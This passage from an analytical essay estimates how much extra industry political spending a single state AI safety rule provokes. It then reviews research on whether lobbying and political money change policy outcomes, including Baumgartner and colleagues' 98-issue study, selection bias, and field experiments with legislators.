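| Announced | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Share that state safety laws induced (assumed) | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Share spent within the period (assumed) | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Share due to this one rule (assumed) | 5% | 10% | 25% |
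| Induced spending for one rule | $0.4 million | $3 million | $16 million |

The share of the announced sum that was spent ranges from a little under 40%, which is the reported spending on federal candidates, to everything except the $20 million left over. For the share due to one rule, 10% is an equal split among ten laws, and 25% is slightly more than the Bores race's share of the network's candidate spending.

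The middle estimate is 3% of the headline sum. The high estimate is 40 times the low one, which somewhat overstates the real uncertainty, since all three shares are unlikely to be at the same extreme. The choice of headline sum matters much less. Starting from the $80.8 million in the filings would give a middle estimate of $2.4 million, and starting from $140 million would give $4.2 million.

If Build American AI spent the full $10 million it announced, issue advertising made up about a fifth of the network's visible spending. Applying that share to the $3 million gives about $0.6 million for issue advertising and $2.4 million for elections.

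The companies pay for lobbying separately, so it adds to the super PAC spending. Suppose a quarter of the $11 million yearly increase in lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia was opposition induced by state safety laws. This share is lower than for the super PAC because the increase also reflects the companies' growth, their other disputes and Anthropic's support for some regulation. If one rule accounts for a tenth of that opposition, it induced about $0.3 million a year, or $0.6 million over a two-year election cycle. This estimate covers only three companies' federal lobbying, so the true figure could easily be several times higher.

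### The response of the rule's supporters

Spending against AI regulation can prompt spending in favor of it. Public First's organizers formed it in response to Leading the Future, according to Gizmodo. When Anthropic gave $20 million to the affiliated nonprofit, Public First Action, in February 2026, it cited the "vast resources" going to opponents of AI regulation, WYSU reports. By the end of June, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, and credited a backlash against the industry's super PACs, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

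Some of this money would have come anyway and must be subtracted here too. Leicht, in *The Flood*, expects employees of AI companies to become very rich when the companies go public, and many of them already care about AI safety. They would probably give to politics even if Leading the Future shut down.

For the part that really is a response, a simple adjustment is

net opposition = S − cR

where S is the induced opposition spending, R is the supporters' spending in response, and c is the number of opposition dollars that one supporter dollar offsets. If S is $3 million, R is $1 million and c is 1, the net figure is $2 million. If c is 2, it is $1 million.

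Eth argues that c is above 1 for Public First because the first dollars spent in a race do more than later ones, polls show that voters want more regulation, and Public First has fewer other causes to pay for. These arguments are reasonable, but the largest test so far gives them little support. Supporters of regulation spent $19 million for Bores against Leading the Future's $8 million, according to Fortune (2026), and Bores lost. Leicht concludes instead that a small amount of opposing money can derail a large effort. But Leicht also says that Lasher was the favorite from the start, so the race is weak evidence for either view.

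The Bores race is also a poor guide to how much supporters spend elsewhere. By Citation Needed's totals, Public First spent $23.3 million across 14 races, $13.2 million of it for Bores. (Fortune's figure for Bores, $19 million, is higher because it includes other groups.) Outside that race, Leading the Future spent about $29 million and Public First about $10 million. So although supporters outspent opponents in the Bores race, opponents spent about three times as much as supporters in the rest of the country.

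If the response is large enough, net opposition is negative, and provoking the companies makes the rule safer. Supporters shouldn't count on this. They also have to pay for the response, and the cost formula Δ × V leaves out what that money could otherwise have achieved. If R lowers Δ, that lost benefit should be added to the cost.

The net figure suits methods that take a single sum for opposition spending. In Kang's model, rival lobbying can already cancel out, so an analyst using it should enter S and R separately. Entering the net figure would count the response twice.

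## What a study of 98 lobbying issues found about money and outcomes

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) studied 98 issues. In its statistical models, a large advantage in resources roughly doubles the odds of changing a policy within two years. The side with more money still won about half the time, which by itself seems to imply that extra industry spending does a rule little harm. The models provide a first odds ratio for lobbying, although some of the numbers changed between the July 2008 manuscript and later versions.

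### How the authors chose the issues

Earlier researchers had mostly studied one or a few political fights, often famous ones. Baumgartner and colleagues wanted a random sample of everything lobbyists work on, but no list of such issues exists. They instead drew organizations at random from the 5,907 that filed disclosure reports with Congress in 1996. Those reports mention 49,518 issues, and each organization's chance of selection was proportional to the number it mentioned. The researchers then asked a lobbyist at each selected organization to name the last federal issue he or she had dealt with. Many wanted to discuss a more interesting issue, but the interviewers steered them back to the most recent one.

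An organization active on 100 issues was therefore 100 times as likely to enter the sample as an organization active on one, but each of its issues then had only a 1-in-100 chance of being picked. The two effects cancel, so an issue's chance of selection depends on how many organizations were lobbying on it. The sample includes both the huge fight over permanent normal trade relations with China and a workers' compensation dispute that depended on the definitions of "boat" and "ship".

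The researchers approached 173 people, and the 98 who agreed to talk (57%) each supplied one issue. The researchers then sought out the other sides, and by 2002 they had interviewed 315 people and identified 2,221 important participants, about 40% of them government officials. They counted everyone who wanted the same outcome on an issue as one "side", whether or not those people worked together. There were 214 sides, and the typical issue had two, one that wanted a change and one that defended existing policy.

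The sample is a poor match for AI safety rules in some ways. It includes no state issues, and the researchers think it undercounts fights that take place only in the courts or in agencies, because the people they interviewed mostly dealt with Congress. It also leaves out causes that seemed too hopeless for any lobbyist to take up, so policy probably changed more often in the sample than it would across all the policies that some company dislikes.

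### What counted as winning

For each issue, the researchers recorded whether policy had changed by the end of the two-year Congress in which they first heard of it, and again at the end of the next Congress. They counted the repeal of the federal estate tax as a significant change. They counted a smaller result as a modest change, such as when a campaign to make insurers cover hearing tests for newborns won 22 federal grants to states of about $150,000 each.

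| Outcome | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

Policy changed on 31% of the issues in the first Congress and on 15% of the remaining 68 in the second. Few of these changes undid a recent rule, so neither figure is a baseline probability for reversal. The study found three cases in which President George W. Bush reversed a policy change made under Bill Clinton.

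Each side then scored 2 if it achieved everything it wanted, 1 if it achieved part of it and 0 if it achieved nothing. A side that wanted no change scored 2 whenever nothing changed.

### The weak correlations

For individual organizations, the correlations between success and resources such as lobbying spending, campaign contributions and membership ranged from −0.04 to 0.08, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no straight-line relationship. For whole sides, the correlation between success and an overall index of resources was 0.08. A correlation of 0.08 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in success.

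The manuscript also reports that the side with more of a given resource got its way on 45% to 56% of issues, depending on the resource. Four months later, Baumgartner's class slides, *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington* (2008), gave revised figures that leave out ties.

| Resource | Side with more of it won, July 2008 | Side with more of it won, November 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying spending | 52% | 52% |
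| Campaign contributions | 47% | 50% |
| Members | 53% | 50% |
| Companies' financial resources | 48% | 53% |
| Former officials working as lobbyists | 55% | 63% |
| Committee leaders and senior agency officials as allies | 56% | 60% |
| Party leaders or the White House as allies | 45% | 78% |

The printed book seems to follow the revision. *Partners in Advocacy* (Mahoney and Baumgartner, 2015) cites the book for the 78% figure and for a 50% win rate for the side with more campaign contributions. So the range for money is now 50% to 53%, not 45% to 56%. The side with more top officials usually won.

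Baumgartner and colleagues argue that if money bought influence, the richer side should win 80% of the time, or at least 60%. The side that spent more on lobbying won 52% of 58 issues. That result is statistically compatible with a true rate from about 39% to 65%, so it rules out 80% but not 60%.

The study attributes the weak relationship partly to opponents responding to each other. The correlation between the two camps' resources was 0.44 on issues where policy stayed the same and 0.40 where it changed. Large campaigns tend to face large opposing campaigns, as Leading the Future faced Public First.

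Sides also mixed rich and poor organizations. The average corporation in the study spent about $1 million on lobbying and the average citizen group under $180,000, but the two were often on the same side. In a fight over generic AIDS drugs for Africa, the drug industry's trade association faced ACT UP, a protest group with no lobbyists and, by its own account, no paid staff. Counting everyone on each side makes the gap in resources much smaller. According to the study, this mixing makes a strong correlation between wealth and success impossible. The mixing explains well why rich organizations have unremarkable records, but not why richer *sides* also won only half the time.

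Money also doesn't guarantee lawmakers' attention. *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) describes a campaign to abolish a 3% federal tax on telephone bills. The campaign had the phone companies' money, the backing of nearly 100 groups and no organized opposition. The House passed the bill with two votes against, but Senate leaders had other priorities. Supporters then attached the bill to a spending measure, which the president vetoed for other reasons. By the next Congress, the budget surplus that would have paid for the tax cut was gone. In the whole sample, 18 issues had organized interests on only one side, and policy changed on eight of them, about the same rate as on the rest.

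The researchers did not conclude from this that money is irrelevant. One lobbyist told them about a legislator who voted the way the lobbyist wanted but refused to press colleagues to do the same. The lobbyist said this was because the legislator hoped to raise money from technology companies. A study of votes alone would have counted the legislator as an ally and missed the refusal.

### What the models add

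The correlations mix sides that want change with sides that don't, and they don't account for opponents' resources. Baumgartner and colleagues fixed both problems in their last analysis. They measured a side's comparative resource advantage by subtracting its opponents' combined scores on the resource index from its own. They fitted one model to 63 sides defending existing policy and another to 107 sides challenging it. Both models control for the number of mid-level government allies, opposition from the administration, Congress and organized interests, and other obstacles such as cost.

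To show the size of the effect, the authors compare a side at the 20th percentile of comparative resource advantage, which is poorer relative to its opponents than most, with a side at the 80th. The odds ratios follow from their probabilities:

| After two years | Defenders | Challengers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success at the 20th percentile | 76% | 17% |
| As odds | 0.76 / 0.24 = 3.17 | 0.17 / 0.83 = 0.205 |
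| Chance of success at the 80th percentile | 94% | 32% |
| As odds | 0.94 / 0.06 = 15.67 | 0.32 / 0.68 = 0.471 |
| Odds ratio | 15.67 / 3.17 = about 4.9 | 0.471 / 0.205 = about 2.3 |

Success for a challenger here means at least modest change. The two effects are similar in percentage points (18 and 15), even though one odds ratio is twice the other.

AI companies defend the status quo before a rule is adopted and challenge it afterward, so 4.9 is the relevant figure for blocking a rule and 2.3 for reversing one. If a rule has a 4% chance of repeal over two years, an odds ratio of 2.3 raises that to about 9%. But that ratio is for a move from the 20th percentile to the 80th, which is very large, and the extra spending prompted by one state law would seldom move the companies that far.

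The estimates are also imprecise. Given sampling error, the odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4 to 17 for defenders and from about 1.1 to 4.6 for challengers.

After four years, the estimated effect for challengers is close to zero. Their coefficient, which is the natural logarithm of the odds ratio for one extra point on the index, falls from 0.72 after two years to 0.06 (standard error 0.22) after four. For the same move from the 20th to the 80th percentile, a coefficient of 0.06 gives an odds ratio of about 1.07, but the data are compatible with ratios from 0.65 to 1.8. The defenders' coefficient also falls, from 1.24 to 0.64, which gives an odds ratio of about 2.3.

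The study suggests the advantage of money may fade over time. If so, money mostly sped up changes that poorer challengers also achieved a little later. But the model includes so few sides that the apparent fading could easily be due to chance.

The two-year figure for challengers is also shaky. In the November 2008 slides, Baumgartner gives a coefficient of 0.54 with a standard error of 0.30, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The slides still show the chance of success rising from 17% to 32%, which was probably calculated from the older coefficient of 0.72. That rise is an odds ratio of 2.3, which has a logarithm of 0.83, so the two percentiles would be 0.83 / 0.72, or about 1.16 index points, apart. If that distance didn't change, the new coefficient gives a logarithm of 0.54 × 1.16, or about 0.62, which is an odds ratio of about 1.9 and a rise from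 17% to only 28%.

The slides are more recent than the printed book, and their win rates match the book's wherever the two can be compared, so their figure of 1.9 for reversal is probably the better one. There may well be no effect, though.

The raw counts show a similar pattern. On 80 issues, organized interests were active on both sides. Challengers had a large resource advantage on 12 of these, and policy changed on five (42%). Where the sides were closer to even, policy changed on 26 of 61 (43%). Defenders had a large advantage on the other seven, and policy changed on only one. A large advantage therefore had no visible effect for challengers over four years, but it may have helped defenders considerably. With only 12 and seven issues in these groups, one or two different outcomes would change this pattern.

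### Why the index has no price in dollars

The index cannot be used to calculate how many dollars would move a side from the 20th percentile to the 80th, because it averages ten items, each first converted to standard deviations. The items include total lobbying spending, campaign contributions, the number of lobbyists, the number of former officials among them, the number of members, and indexes of budgets, staff, sales and employees.

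If companies raise their side's lobbying spending by one standard deviation and nothing else changes, the index rises by only 0.1. With a coefficient of 0.72, that raises the challengers' odds of success by about 7%. In practice the change would be larger, because the extra money would also pay for more lobbyists and former officials, who are counted separately in the index. But the index also includes a company's sales, which stay the same when it doubles its political budget.

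A more serious problem is that the index measures an organization's overall resources rather than what it spends on the issue at hand. The lobbying figure is each organization's total, so a company with a large Washington office counts as rich on every issue it joins, including those where it does little more than sign a letter. The odds ratios therefore describe what happens when one side has bigger members than its opponents. They don't measure the effect of induced spending, where the same companies put more effort into one fight.

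The index is also silent on super PACs, which appeared in 2010. The contributions it covers went to candidates and parties.

The models are still useful if the analyst can judge how far induced spending would move the companies in the ranking of sides. Because the model works with logarithms of odds, the odds ratio for part of the distance is

k = K^f

where K is the odds ratio for the whole move from the 20th percentile to the 80th and f is the fraction of that distance. With K at 2.3, half the distance gives an odds ratio of about 1.5 and a tenth gives about 1.09. With K at 1.9, the same fractions give about 1.4 and 1.07. The judgment about f is a guess, and it probably matters more than the choice between 1.9 and 2.3.

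### Presidents mattered more than money

Existing policy had an 88% chance of surviving two years when the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29% chance when it was. The odds differ by a factor of about 18, compared with 4.9 for resources. For challengers, opposition from the administration cut the chance of success from 24% to 6%. Opposition from members of Congress made no clear difference in either model.

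These figures rest on small counts. Significant policy change followed within two years on seven of the 12 issues where the administration actively opposed existing policy, and on one of the 18 where it actively defended it. Presidents probably prefer fights they can win, so some of the gap reflects their choice of issues rather than their power. The AIDS drugs case shows that power more clearly. The drug companies had more resources, and Congress dropped the provision they opposed from a trade bill, but President Clinton then put it into effect by executive order.

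Two of the issues are reversals of the kind that supporters of AI rules fear. At the very end of the Clinton administration, the federal workplace safety agency issued ergonomics rules meant to reduce injuries from repetitive or strenuous work. Unions had wanted the rules for years, and business groups were furious. Before the 2000 election, one business lobbyist told the researchers that a Bush administration would be less likely to go through with the rules, and his trade group was raising money for the Bush campaign. After Bush won, the Republican Congress repealed the rules in 2001, before employers had to comply with them, in votes largely along party lines, and Bush signed the repeal. His labor secretary promised new rules, but the administration never produced them and left the much weaker old ones in place. Supporters of state AI laws might face a similar risk if they accept the promise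 of a federal standard to be written later.

The other reversal concerned mining. In 1997 the top lawyer at the Department of the Interior concluded that an 1872 law allows only one mill site, used for processing ore, per mining claim. The opinion threatened large mines, which need more room. The industry asked Congress to overturn it, but only the Senate agreed. By the end of 1999 the industry had won an exemption for a single proposed mine in Washington state. After Bush took office in 2001, his appointees at the department withdrew the policy altogether.

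Years of lobbying had won the mining companies one exemption. They got everything else they wanted after the president changed in 2001, though they had not suddenly become richer. The ergonomics rules were also reversed within months of that change. An analyst who had assumed a constant yearly chance of reversal would have been badly wrong about the timing in both cases. It's harder to say how much political money contributed to either reversal, since that depends on whether the money helped Bush win.

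Baumgartner and colleagues judge that Bush's victory substantially affected more than 15% of the issues that carried over from one Congress to the next, mostly ones that divided the parties. The share was 43% among issues that strongly divided the parties and 14% among those that divided them somewhat. Only one nonpartisan issue, a dispute about steel tariffs, sped up or reversed because of the election. A safety rule that both parties support is probably much less exposed to a change of president than one that only one party supports.

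### Past advantage and the status quo

Baumgartner and colleagues argue that the correlations are weak because policy disputes are nearly always about changing existing policy, which already reflects decades of lobbying. The wealthy have probably already got what they wanted. An industry can therefore have enormous influence and still win only half of its current fights. Endeavors, a magazine that covered the book, gives the example of the oil lobby, which already enjoys an economy built on its product and works hard to keep things as they are.

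Baumgartner puts the argument as an equation. Assume that

policy = power + E

where E stands for chance. Over a few years, then,

change in policy = change in power + E

If nobody's power changes much in that time, policy changes are random. They will sometimes favor the rich side and sometimes the poor side, so a study like this one will find no relationship between money and outcomes.

Induced spending, however, is a change in power. By the study's reasoning, a new campaign that strengthens one side should move policy, and according to the slides, new interests do change policy if they organize for long enough. The theory explains why long-established resources are a poor guide to who wins the next fight, but it gives no reason to think that a sudden increase in spending is harmless.

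Subtracting the old policy from the new one in the equation leaves the difference between two draws of chance, another consequence that the slides leave out. Suppose supporters pass a safety rule in an unusually lucky year, with a friendly governor and a recent scandal. Their luck will probably be worse in later years, so policy will tend to drift back toward what the companies want, even if the companies spend nothing extra. The ergonomics rules, which a departing administration issued after its party had lost the election, fit this pattern well. A rule that passes narrowly in exceptional circumstances should therefore be given a higher baseline probability of repeal than one with steady support.

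The theory also fits AI less well than it fits oil or banking, because rules for frontier models are new and have not had decades to settle. Before the first of these rules passed, the companies had the status quo they wanted mostly because legislators had not yet addressed the subject.

### Later work on the same question

Most of the follow-up studies reuse the same 98 issues, so they can refine the original results but can't show whether those results hold for other issues. In *Assessing business advantage in Washington lobbying*, Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues examined how business fared against different kinds of opponents. According to a news summary, *Businesses don't always get what they want* (2015), businesses and the citizen groups that opposed them were about equally likely to succeed. Over a shorter period, businesses succeeded only about a quarter of the time.

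In a similar count in the 2008 manuscript, business beat labor unions on nine of the 11 issues where they were opponents. Business won nine and lost seven against citizen groups allied with unions or professional associations. If that pattern still holds, a safety rule is less likely to be blocked or repealed when a broad coalition supports it than when only unions do.

The best predictor of winning is having government officials lead the fight for your side, so Mahoney and Baumgartner asked why officials decide to do this. They found that officials respond to the strength of a whole side, not to the resources of any single group. This suggests that the models above understate the effect of money, because they hold the number of mid-level government allies constant. Their odds ratios therefore exclude any effect money has by attracting those allies.

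Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts the 98-issue study with work by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who used different data and found that policy does tend to follow the wishes of the leading interest groups. Both findings can be true, because Gilens and Page looked at which groups favored or opposed a policy, not at how much money each side had. Sunlight Foundation also reports that, after adjusting for inflation, an organization had to spend $2.36 million on lobbying in 1998 to be among the 100 biggest business spenders, and $4.93 million in 2009. A side that counted as rich in the original study might therefore have only ordinary resources now.

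In *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues return to the issues from their original study to examine whether the winners are still the winners and whether business has gained on citizen groups. The abstract doesn't give results. Twenty years of outcomes would be much better evidence than four years on whether a rule survives, and might settle whether the effect of money on challengers really fades.

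Anyone can also check the odds ratios using the project's web page, *Documentation, Papers, and Publications*, which offers data for recreating the book's analyses, minus a few observations that would have identified the people interviewed. An analyst could estimate an effect per dollar by refitting the challengers' model with lobbying spending in place of the ten-item index, but that spending would be an organization's total for lobbying, not its spending on a single issue.

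## Why a weak correlation can hide a real effect

In the 98-issue study, the side with more money won about half the time. That finding comes from comparing different fights, and strategic selection may make it a poor guide to what would happen in a single fight if the companies spent more.

### Spending most where winning is hardest

Suppose an industry faces 200 political fights. It spends $1 million on each of the 100 easy ones and has a 60% chance of winning each. In the 100 hard ones, $1 million would give it only a 20% chance, so it spends $10 million on each, which raises its chance by 15 percentage points, to 35%. The industry wins 60 of the easy fights and 35 of the hard ones.

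The extra money won 15 fights that the industry would otherwise have lost, and it roughly doubled the odds of winning each hard fight, from 0.25 to 0.54. But a researcher who sees only the spending and the results will find that cheap campaigns won 60% of the time and expensive ones 35%. The correlation between spending and winning is −0.25, and the odds ratio is 0.36, as if spending more cut the odds of winning by almost two-thirds.

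The same 15-point effect can also produce no correlation. If the baseline chance of winning the hard fights had been 45% instead of 20%, the expensive campaigns would have won 60% of the time, the same as the cheap ones. So a correlation near zero, like the one in the 98-issue study, is compatible with money having a large effect or none.

Kalla and Broockman (2016) explain in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* that contributors may give most to legislators whose support is in doubt and nothing to those already on their side. Even if the contributions win votes, the legislators who got money may then vote with the contributors less often than those who got none.

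### Joining fights that are already going well

Selection can also make spending look more effective than it is. Suppose spending has no effect, and the industry spends $10 million on each fight it has a 60% chance of winning and $1 million on each fight it has a 20% chance of winning. The $10 million campaigns will win three times as often as the $1 million ones.

To some extent, lobbyists do choose bills that are already likely to advance. Members of Congress introduce more than 8,000 bills in each two-year session, and about 400 become law, so a lobbyist who picked a bill at random would almost certainly waste the effort. *Congressional and Presidential Effects on the Demand for Lobbying* (Baumgartner, Larsen-Price and colleagues, 2011) tracked lobbying registrations in 56 issue areas from 1996 to 2003. More lobbyists registered where Congress held more hearings, probably because a hearing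 is a sign that Congress is about to act on an issue. If researchers compared heavily lobbied bills with neglected ones, they would credit lobbyists with progress that was already likely and had attracted the lobbying.

Hall and Deardorff (2006) describe a similar pattern among legislators. In their theory, lobbyists mostly give information and labor to legislators who already agree with them, helping them do more for the shared cause. These allies would have voted the same way anyway, so a simple comparison of votes exaggerates how many minds the lobbyists changed. It also misses the effect of the help on work other than voting. For example, a legislator who wanted to repeal an AI rule but lacked the staff to draft a bill may be able to introduce one with lobbyists' help.

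Both biases probably affect the 98-issue study, and nobody knows which is larger. Widening the range around the study's odds ratios in both directions is therefore safer than just raising them to correct for selection.

### Rival spending, poor records and bills that never get a vote

Spending by both sides can affect whether a rule is repealed even if spending and repeal are uncorrelated. If the companies' extra $10 million raises the chance of repeal by 15 percentage points and the supporters' spending in response lowers it by 15, repeal will be as likely as if neither side had spent the extra money. Either side would still have done worse by not spending.

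*Lobbying and Legislative Representation* (Serlin and You, 2025) finds that opposing groups rarely lobby the same member of Congress. In votes on the environment, healthcare and immigration, groups on at least one side of the bill had lobbied the legislator in 19% of cases, and groups on both sides in only 2%. But rivals can cancel each other out without lobbying the same legislator, if each side strengthens its own allies.

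Lobbying records are also poor. Federal law doesn't require lobbyists to disclose which legislators they contacted, so Serlin and You had to infer this from the lobbyists' own campaign contributions. Lobbyists don't have to report much of their routine contact with agency staff either. Random errors in measuring spending pull its estimated effect toward zero. If half of the variation in the measure is noise, the estimate will be about half the true effect. This is a particular problem for the 98-issue study, which uses organization-wide budgets.

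Finally, most studies of votes miss the bills that never reach one. Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin require groups to report which bills they lobby on and which side they take. *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (Butler and Miller, 2022) used these records to follow bills through the three legislatures. Lobbying did not win over the committee members handling the bills, but it strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda. It predicted outcomes best when groups lobbied against a bill.

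Selection could explain part of these correlations, but they suggest that lobbying helps companies more in blocking a proposed rule than in repealing one already in force.

### What donors get from Congress

In an experiment, researchers decide at random who gets the treatment, which removes selection. Kalla and Broockman worked with CREDO Action, a liberal group that was asking members of Congress to support a bill banning a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group requested meetings with 191 House members of one party who had not yet cosponsored the bill. In every district, the CREDO members who wanted to meet had donated to political campaigns. The researchers sorted the offices into sets of three similar ones and randomly chose one office in each set to receive an email that described the visitors as political donors. The emails to the others described them as concerned constituents.

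The member of Congress or the chief of staff agreed to a meeting in 12.5% of the offices that knew about the donations (8 of 64) and in 2.4% of the others (3 of 127), an odds ratio of about 5.9. The donors were only slightly more likely to get a meeting of any kind (48% against 43%), but they met more important people. The counts are small, so the true ratio could be much lower or higher, though chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. The email also didn't claim that the visitors had given to that particular legislator, and someone who hands over a large check in person might well get more access.

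A meeting with a congressional office is only an early step toward changing a law. Congress never voted on the chemical ban, and the nine legislators who cosponsored it during the experiment were spread evenly between the two groups. *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, a study of lobbying for foreign clients, notes that access has little value in itself but gives lobbyists a chance to influence how Congress drafts a bill. Applying an odds ratio of 5.9 to the chance of repeal would be a serious mistake.

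Donations may not improve access everywhere, either. In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent public records requests to local governments in five states and found no evidence that donors got better treatment. But officials are legally required to answer such requests, so they have less room for favoritism than they do with meeting invitations.

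### Lobbying state legislators

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments with real lobbyists in two state legislatures. In the first, a disabled veteran who campaigned for other veterans briefed randomly chosen legislators, mostly in person, on bills to help veterans. In the other three, lobbyists for colleges sent legislators material on state funding for colleges and students.

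| Lobbyist | Legislators | Measure of support | Support without the treatment | Effect, in percentage points | Highest plausible odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' advocate, 2016 | 81 | Cosponsoring a bill | 16.3% | −1.2 | 1.2 |
| College lobbyist, 2016 | 210 | Tweeting support | 2.9% | −1.4 | 1.5 |
| College lobbyist, 2017 | 206 | Tweeting support | 3.4% | −0.9 | 1.8 |
| Head of a college association, 2018 | 196 | Tweeting support | 0% | 0.0 | Unknown, as nobody tweeted |

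The last column comes from the upper end of each estimate's 95% confidence interval. None of the experiments found an effect, and together they make a large one unlikely. But so few legislators tweeted that even a 50% increase in support would have been hard to detect.

The experiments also cover only part of what lobbyists do. The lobbyists offered information but no money, and they did so when the text of the bills was mostly final. In the first two college experiments, the lobbyist asked every legislator for a tweet but sent the research to only some of them, so the comparison measures the effect of the research alone. He also kept a few party leaders, who have the most control over which bills get a vote, out of the 2016 experiment because he needed to be certain of reaching them.

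The veterans experiment suggests that who delivers the information matters, probably because legislators discount what lobbyists tell them. A nonpartisan member of the legislature's staff gave the same briefing to other legislators, and their support was about 4 points higher than without the briefing. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero, but the same staffer had raised support by about 60% in an experiment the year before.

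Legislators may discount lobbying less when it happens over a meal. For *Social Lobbying* (2022), Grose, Lopez and colleagues worked with a lobbying firm that asked some California legislators to meet at the Capitol, asked others to meet at a restaurant, and left a third group alone. According to *When lobbyists and legislators socialize*, an article by the same researchers in Good Authority, legislators whom the firm met socially were over 25 percentage points more likely to support its policy on social media. Office meetings made no difference. Camp and colleagues give the effect as 12 points, perhaps because the larger figure covers only legislators who accepted the invitation. Both figures measure support on social media, which commits a politician to much less than a vote to repeal a safety law.

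Two experiments measured actual votes, though the pressure came from constituents. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) reports that calls from constituents made Michigan legislators 11% to 12% more likely to support a bill. *Writing Your Representatives*, a review of such evidence, treats this as a rise of 12 percentage points and lists a rise of 20 points from an earlier experiment in New Hampshire. If half the legislators would have voted yes anyway, a 12-point rise is an odds ratio of about 1.6. More calls did not clearly help, since legislators who received 65 responded no more than those who received 22 or 33. Camp and colleagues cite another experiment in which a call from an interest group's own staff had no effect on legislators' support.

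These results suggest that AI companies might change more votes by paying for advertisements that urge constituents to call their legislators than through a lobbyist's briefing. But the companies would need to find enough constituents who want a safety rule repealed.

### From one vote to a repeal

The best recent estimate for votes in Congress comes from Serlin and You. They had no experiment, so they built a statistical model in which each vote depends on the legislator's ideology, the bill's content and the number of groups lobbying that legislator for and against it. On healthcare, a 10% increase in the number of groups lobbying for a bill is associated with a 0.2-percentage-point increase in the legislator's chance of voting yes. The model uses the logarithm of the number of groups, so doubling the number would add about 1.3 points. Doubling would add about 0.6 points on environmental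 bills and about 0.5 on immigration bills, though the immigration effect could easily be zero.

The model doesn't fully remove selection bias. Its estimates are too high if lobbyists seek out legislators who like a particular bill for reasons unrelated to their ideology, and too low if lobbyists seek out reluctant ones.

A 1.3-point effect on each legislator's vote can have a larger effect on whether a bill passes. Suppose a repeal bill is before a chamber of 100 members, and the best forecast puts it 5 votes short, with a standard deviation of 10 votes, so it has about a 31% chance of passing. If lobbying makes every member 1.3 points more likely to vote yes, the expected total rises by 1.3 votes and the chance of passing rises to about 36%, an odds ratio of 1.24. If the lobbying reaches only a fifth of the members, the odds ratio is about 1.04. If the bill is 20 votes short, lobbying every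 member raises its chance only from 2.3% to 3.1%. The bill would still need the approval of the other chamber and the governor or president.

The healthcare result also shows lobbying in defense of an existing law. Serlin and You estimate that lobbying moved legislators slightly to the left on healthcare, mainly because groups lobbied for a children's insurance program and against repeal of the Affordable Care Act. A safety rule will benefit from such lobbying only if somebody is willing to pay for it.

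### Tullock's puzzle

In the early 1970s, the economist Gordon Tullock asked why companies spend so little on politics if the money is effective. Campaign contributions were tiny compared with the value of the policies they supposedly bought.

*Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) argues that contributions mostly don't buy policy. People give more as their incomes rise, much as they spend more on ordinary goods, and contributions have not grown appreciably as a share of the economy in over a century. Only one in four of the earlier studies reviewed in the paper supported the idea that contributions buy legislators' votes. Ansolabehere and his coauthors found little relationship between money and votes after controlling for lasting differences between legislators and between their constituents. They were more puzzled that organized interests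 give at all. But their evidence covers recorded votes and contributions that are legally capped, so it is a weak guide to lobbying over the agenda or to super PACs.

Uncertainty may also keep spending down. Cato Unbound's *How Political Institutions Constrain the Power of Corporate Money in Politics* (2013) describes politics as a market in which some companies get nothing for a large effort, others gain a lot for a small one, and the average return is modest. Parisi (2013), in *The Political Advocacy Paradox*, considers contests in which a large effort achieves disproportionately more than a small one. Companies that can stay out of such a contest often will, which could explain why they enter and leave politics so erratically. If so, a new safety rule could lead companies to spend more than its cost to them would suggest, by pushing them past the point where entering politics pays.

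Other studies report enormous returns on lobbying. *The Market for Political Influence*, an unpublished paper by Shah, cites a 2009 estimate that multinational companies spent $282 million lobbying for a 2004 tax law and saved $88.6 billion, or $314 for every dollar spent. But the calculation assumes that Congress would not have cut the tax at all without the lobbying. Shah also finds that companies received $63 in federal contracts for every dollar of lobbying, and warns that this partly reflects selection. A large weapons manufacturer, for example, would win many contracts without any lobbyists.

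Grotteria's *Follow the Money* reports that the stocks of companies that lobby heavily return 6% to 8% a year more than other stocks. Grotteria interprets this extra return as what investors demand for the risk that political competition will go against the company, rather than as the profit on lobbying. A model built on this idea also produces lobbying budgets that are small relative to the value of the policies at stake.

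Lobbying can earn high returns and still correlate weakly with outcomes if it changes the probability of winning only slightly. With $88.6 billion at stake, the companies would have recovered the $282 million they spent if lobbying raised the chance of the tax cut by just 0.3 percentage points. If it raised the chance by 1 point, they gained $886 million on average, more than $3 for every dollar spent. Lobbying would then be very profitable, but its effect would be too small to help much in predicting who wins. The same arithmetic explains Kang's finding that energy companies profit from very small changes in probability.

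Studies of wins and losses are very unlikely to detect an effect this small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 21%, researchers would need more than 25,000 fights with the extra money and as many without it, even if they could assign the money at random. Detecting the 15-point effect in the invented example would take about 140 of each, and the Baumgartner study had 98 issues in total.

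Even if lobbying returned $3 for every dollar on average, the next dollar might have returned less, since the first lobbyist on an issue may matter a great deal and the fiftieth hardly at all. That could help explain why the companies didn't spend more. Each company also pays for its own lobbying but shares the tax cut with the rest, so it has a reason to leave the work to others. Induced spending comes on top of what companies would have spent anyway, so its effect per dollar is probably below the average.

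### How large an adjustment is defensible

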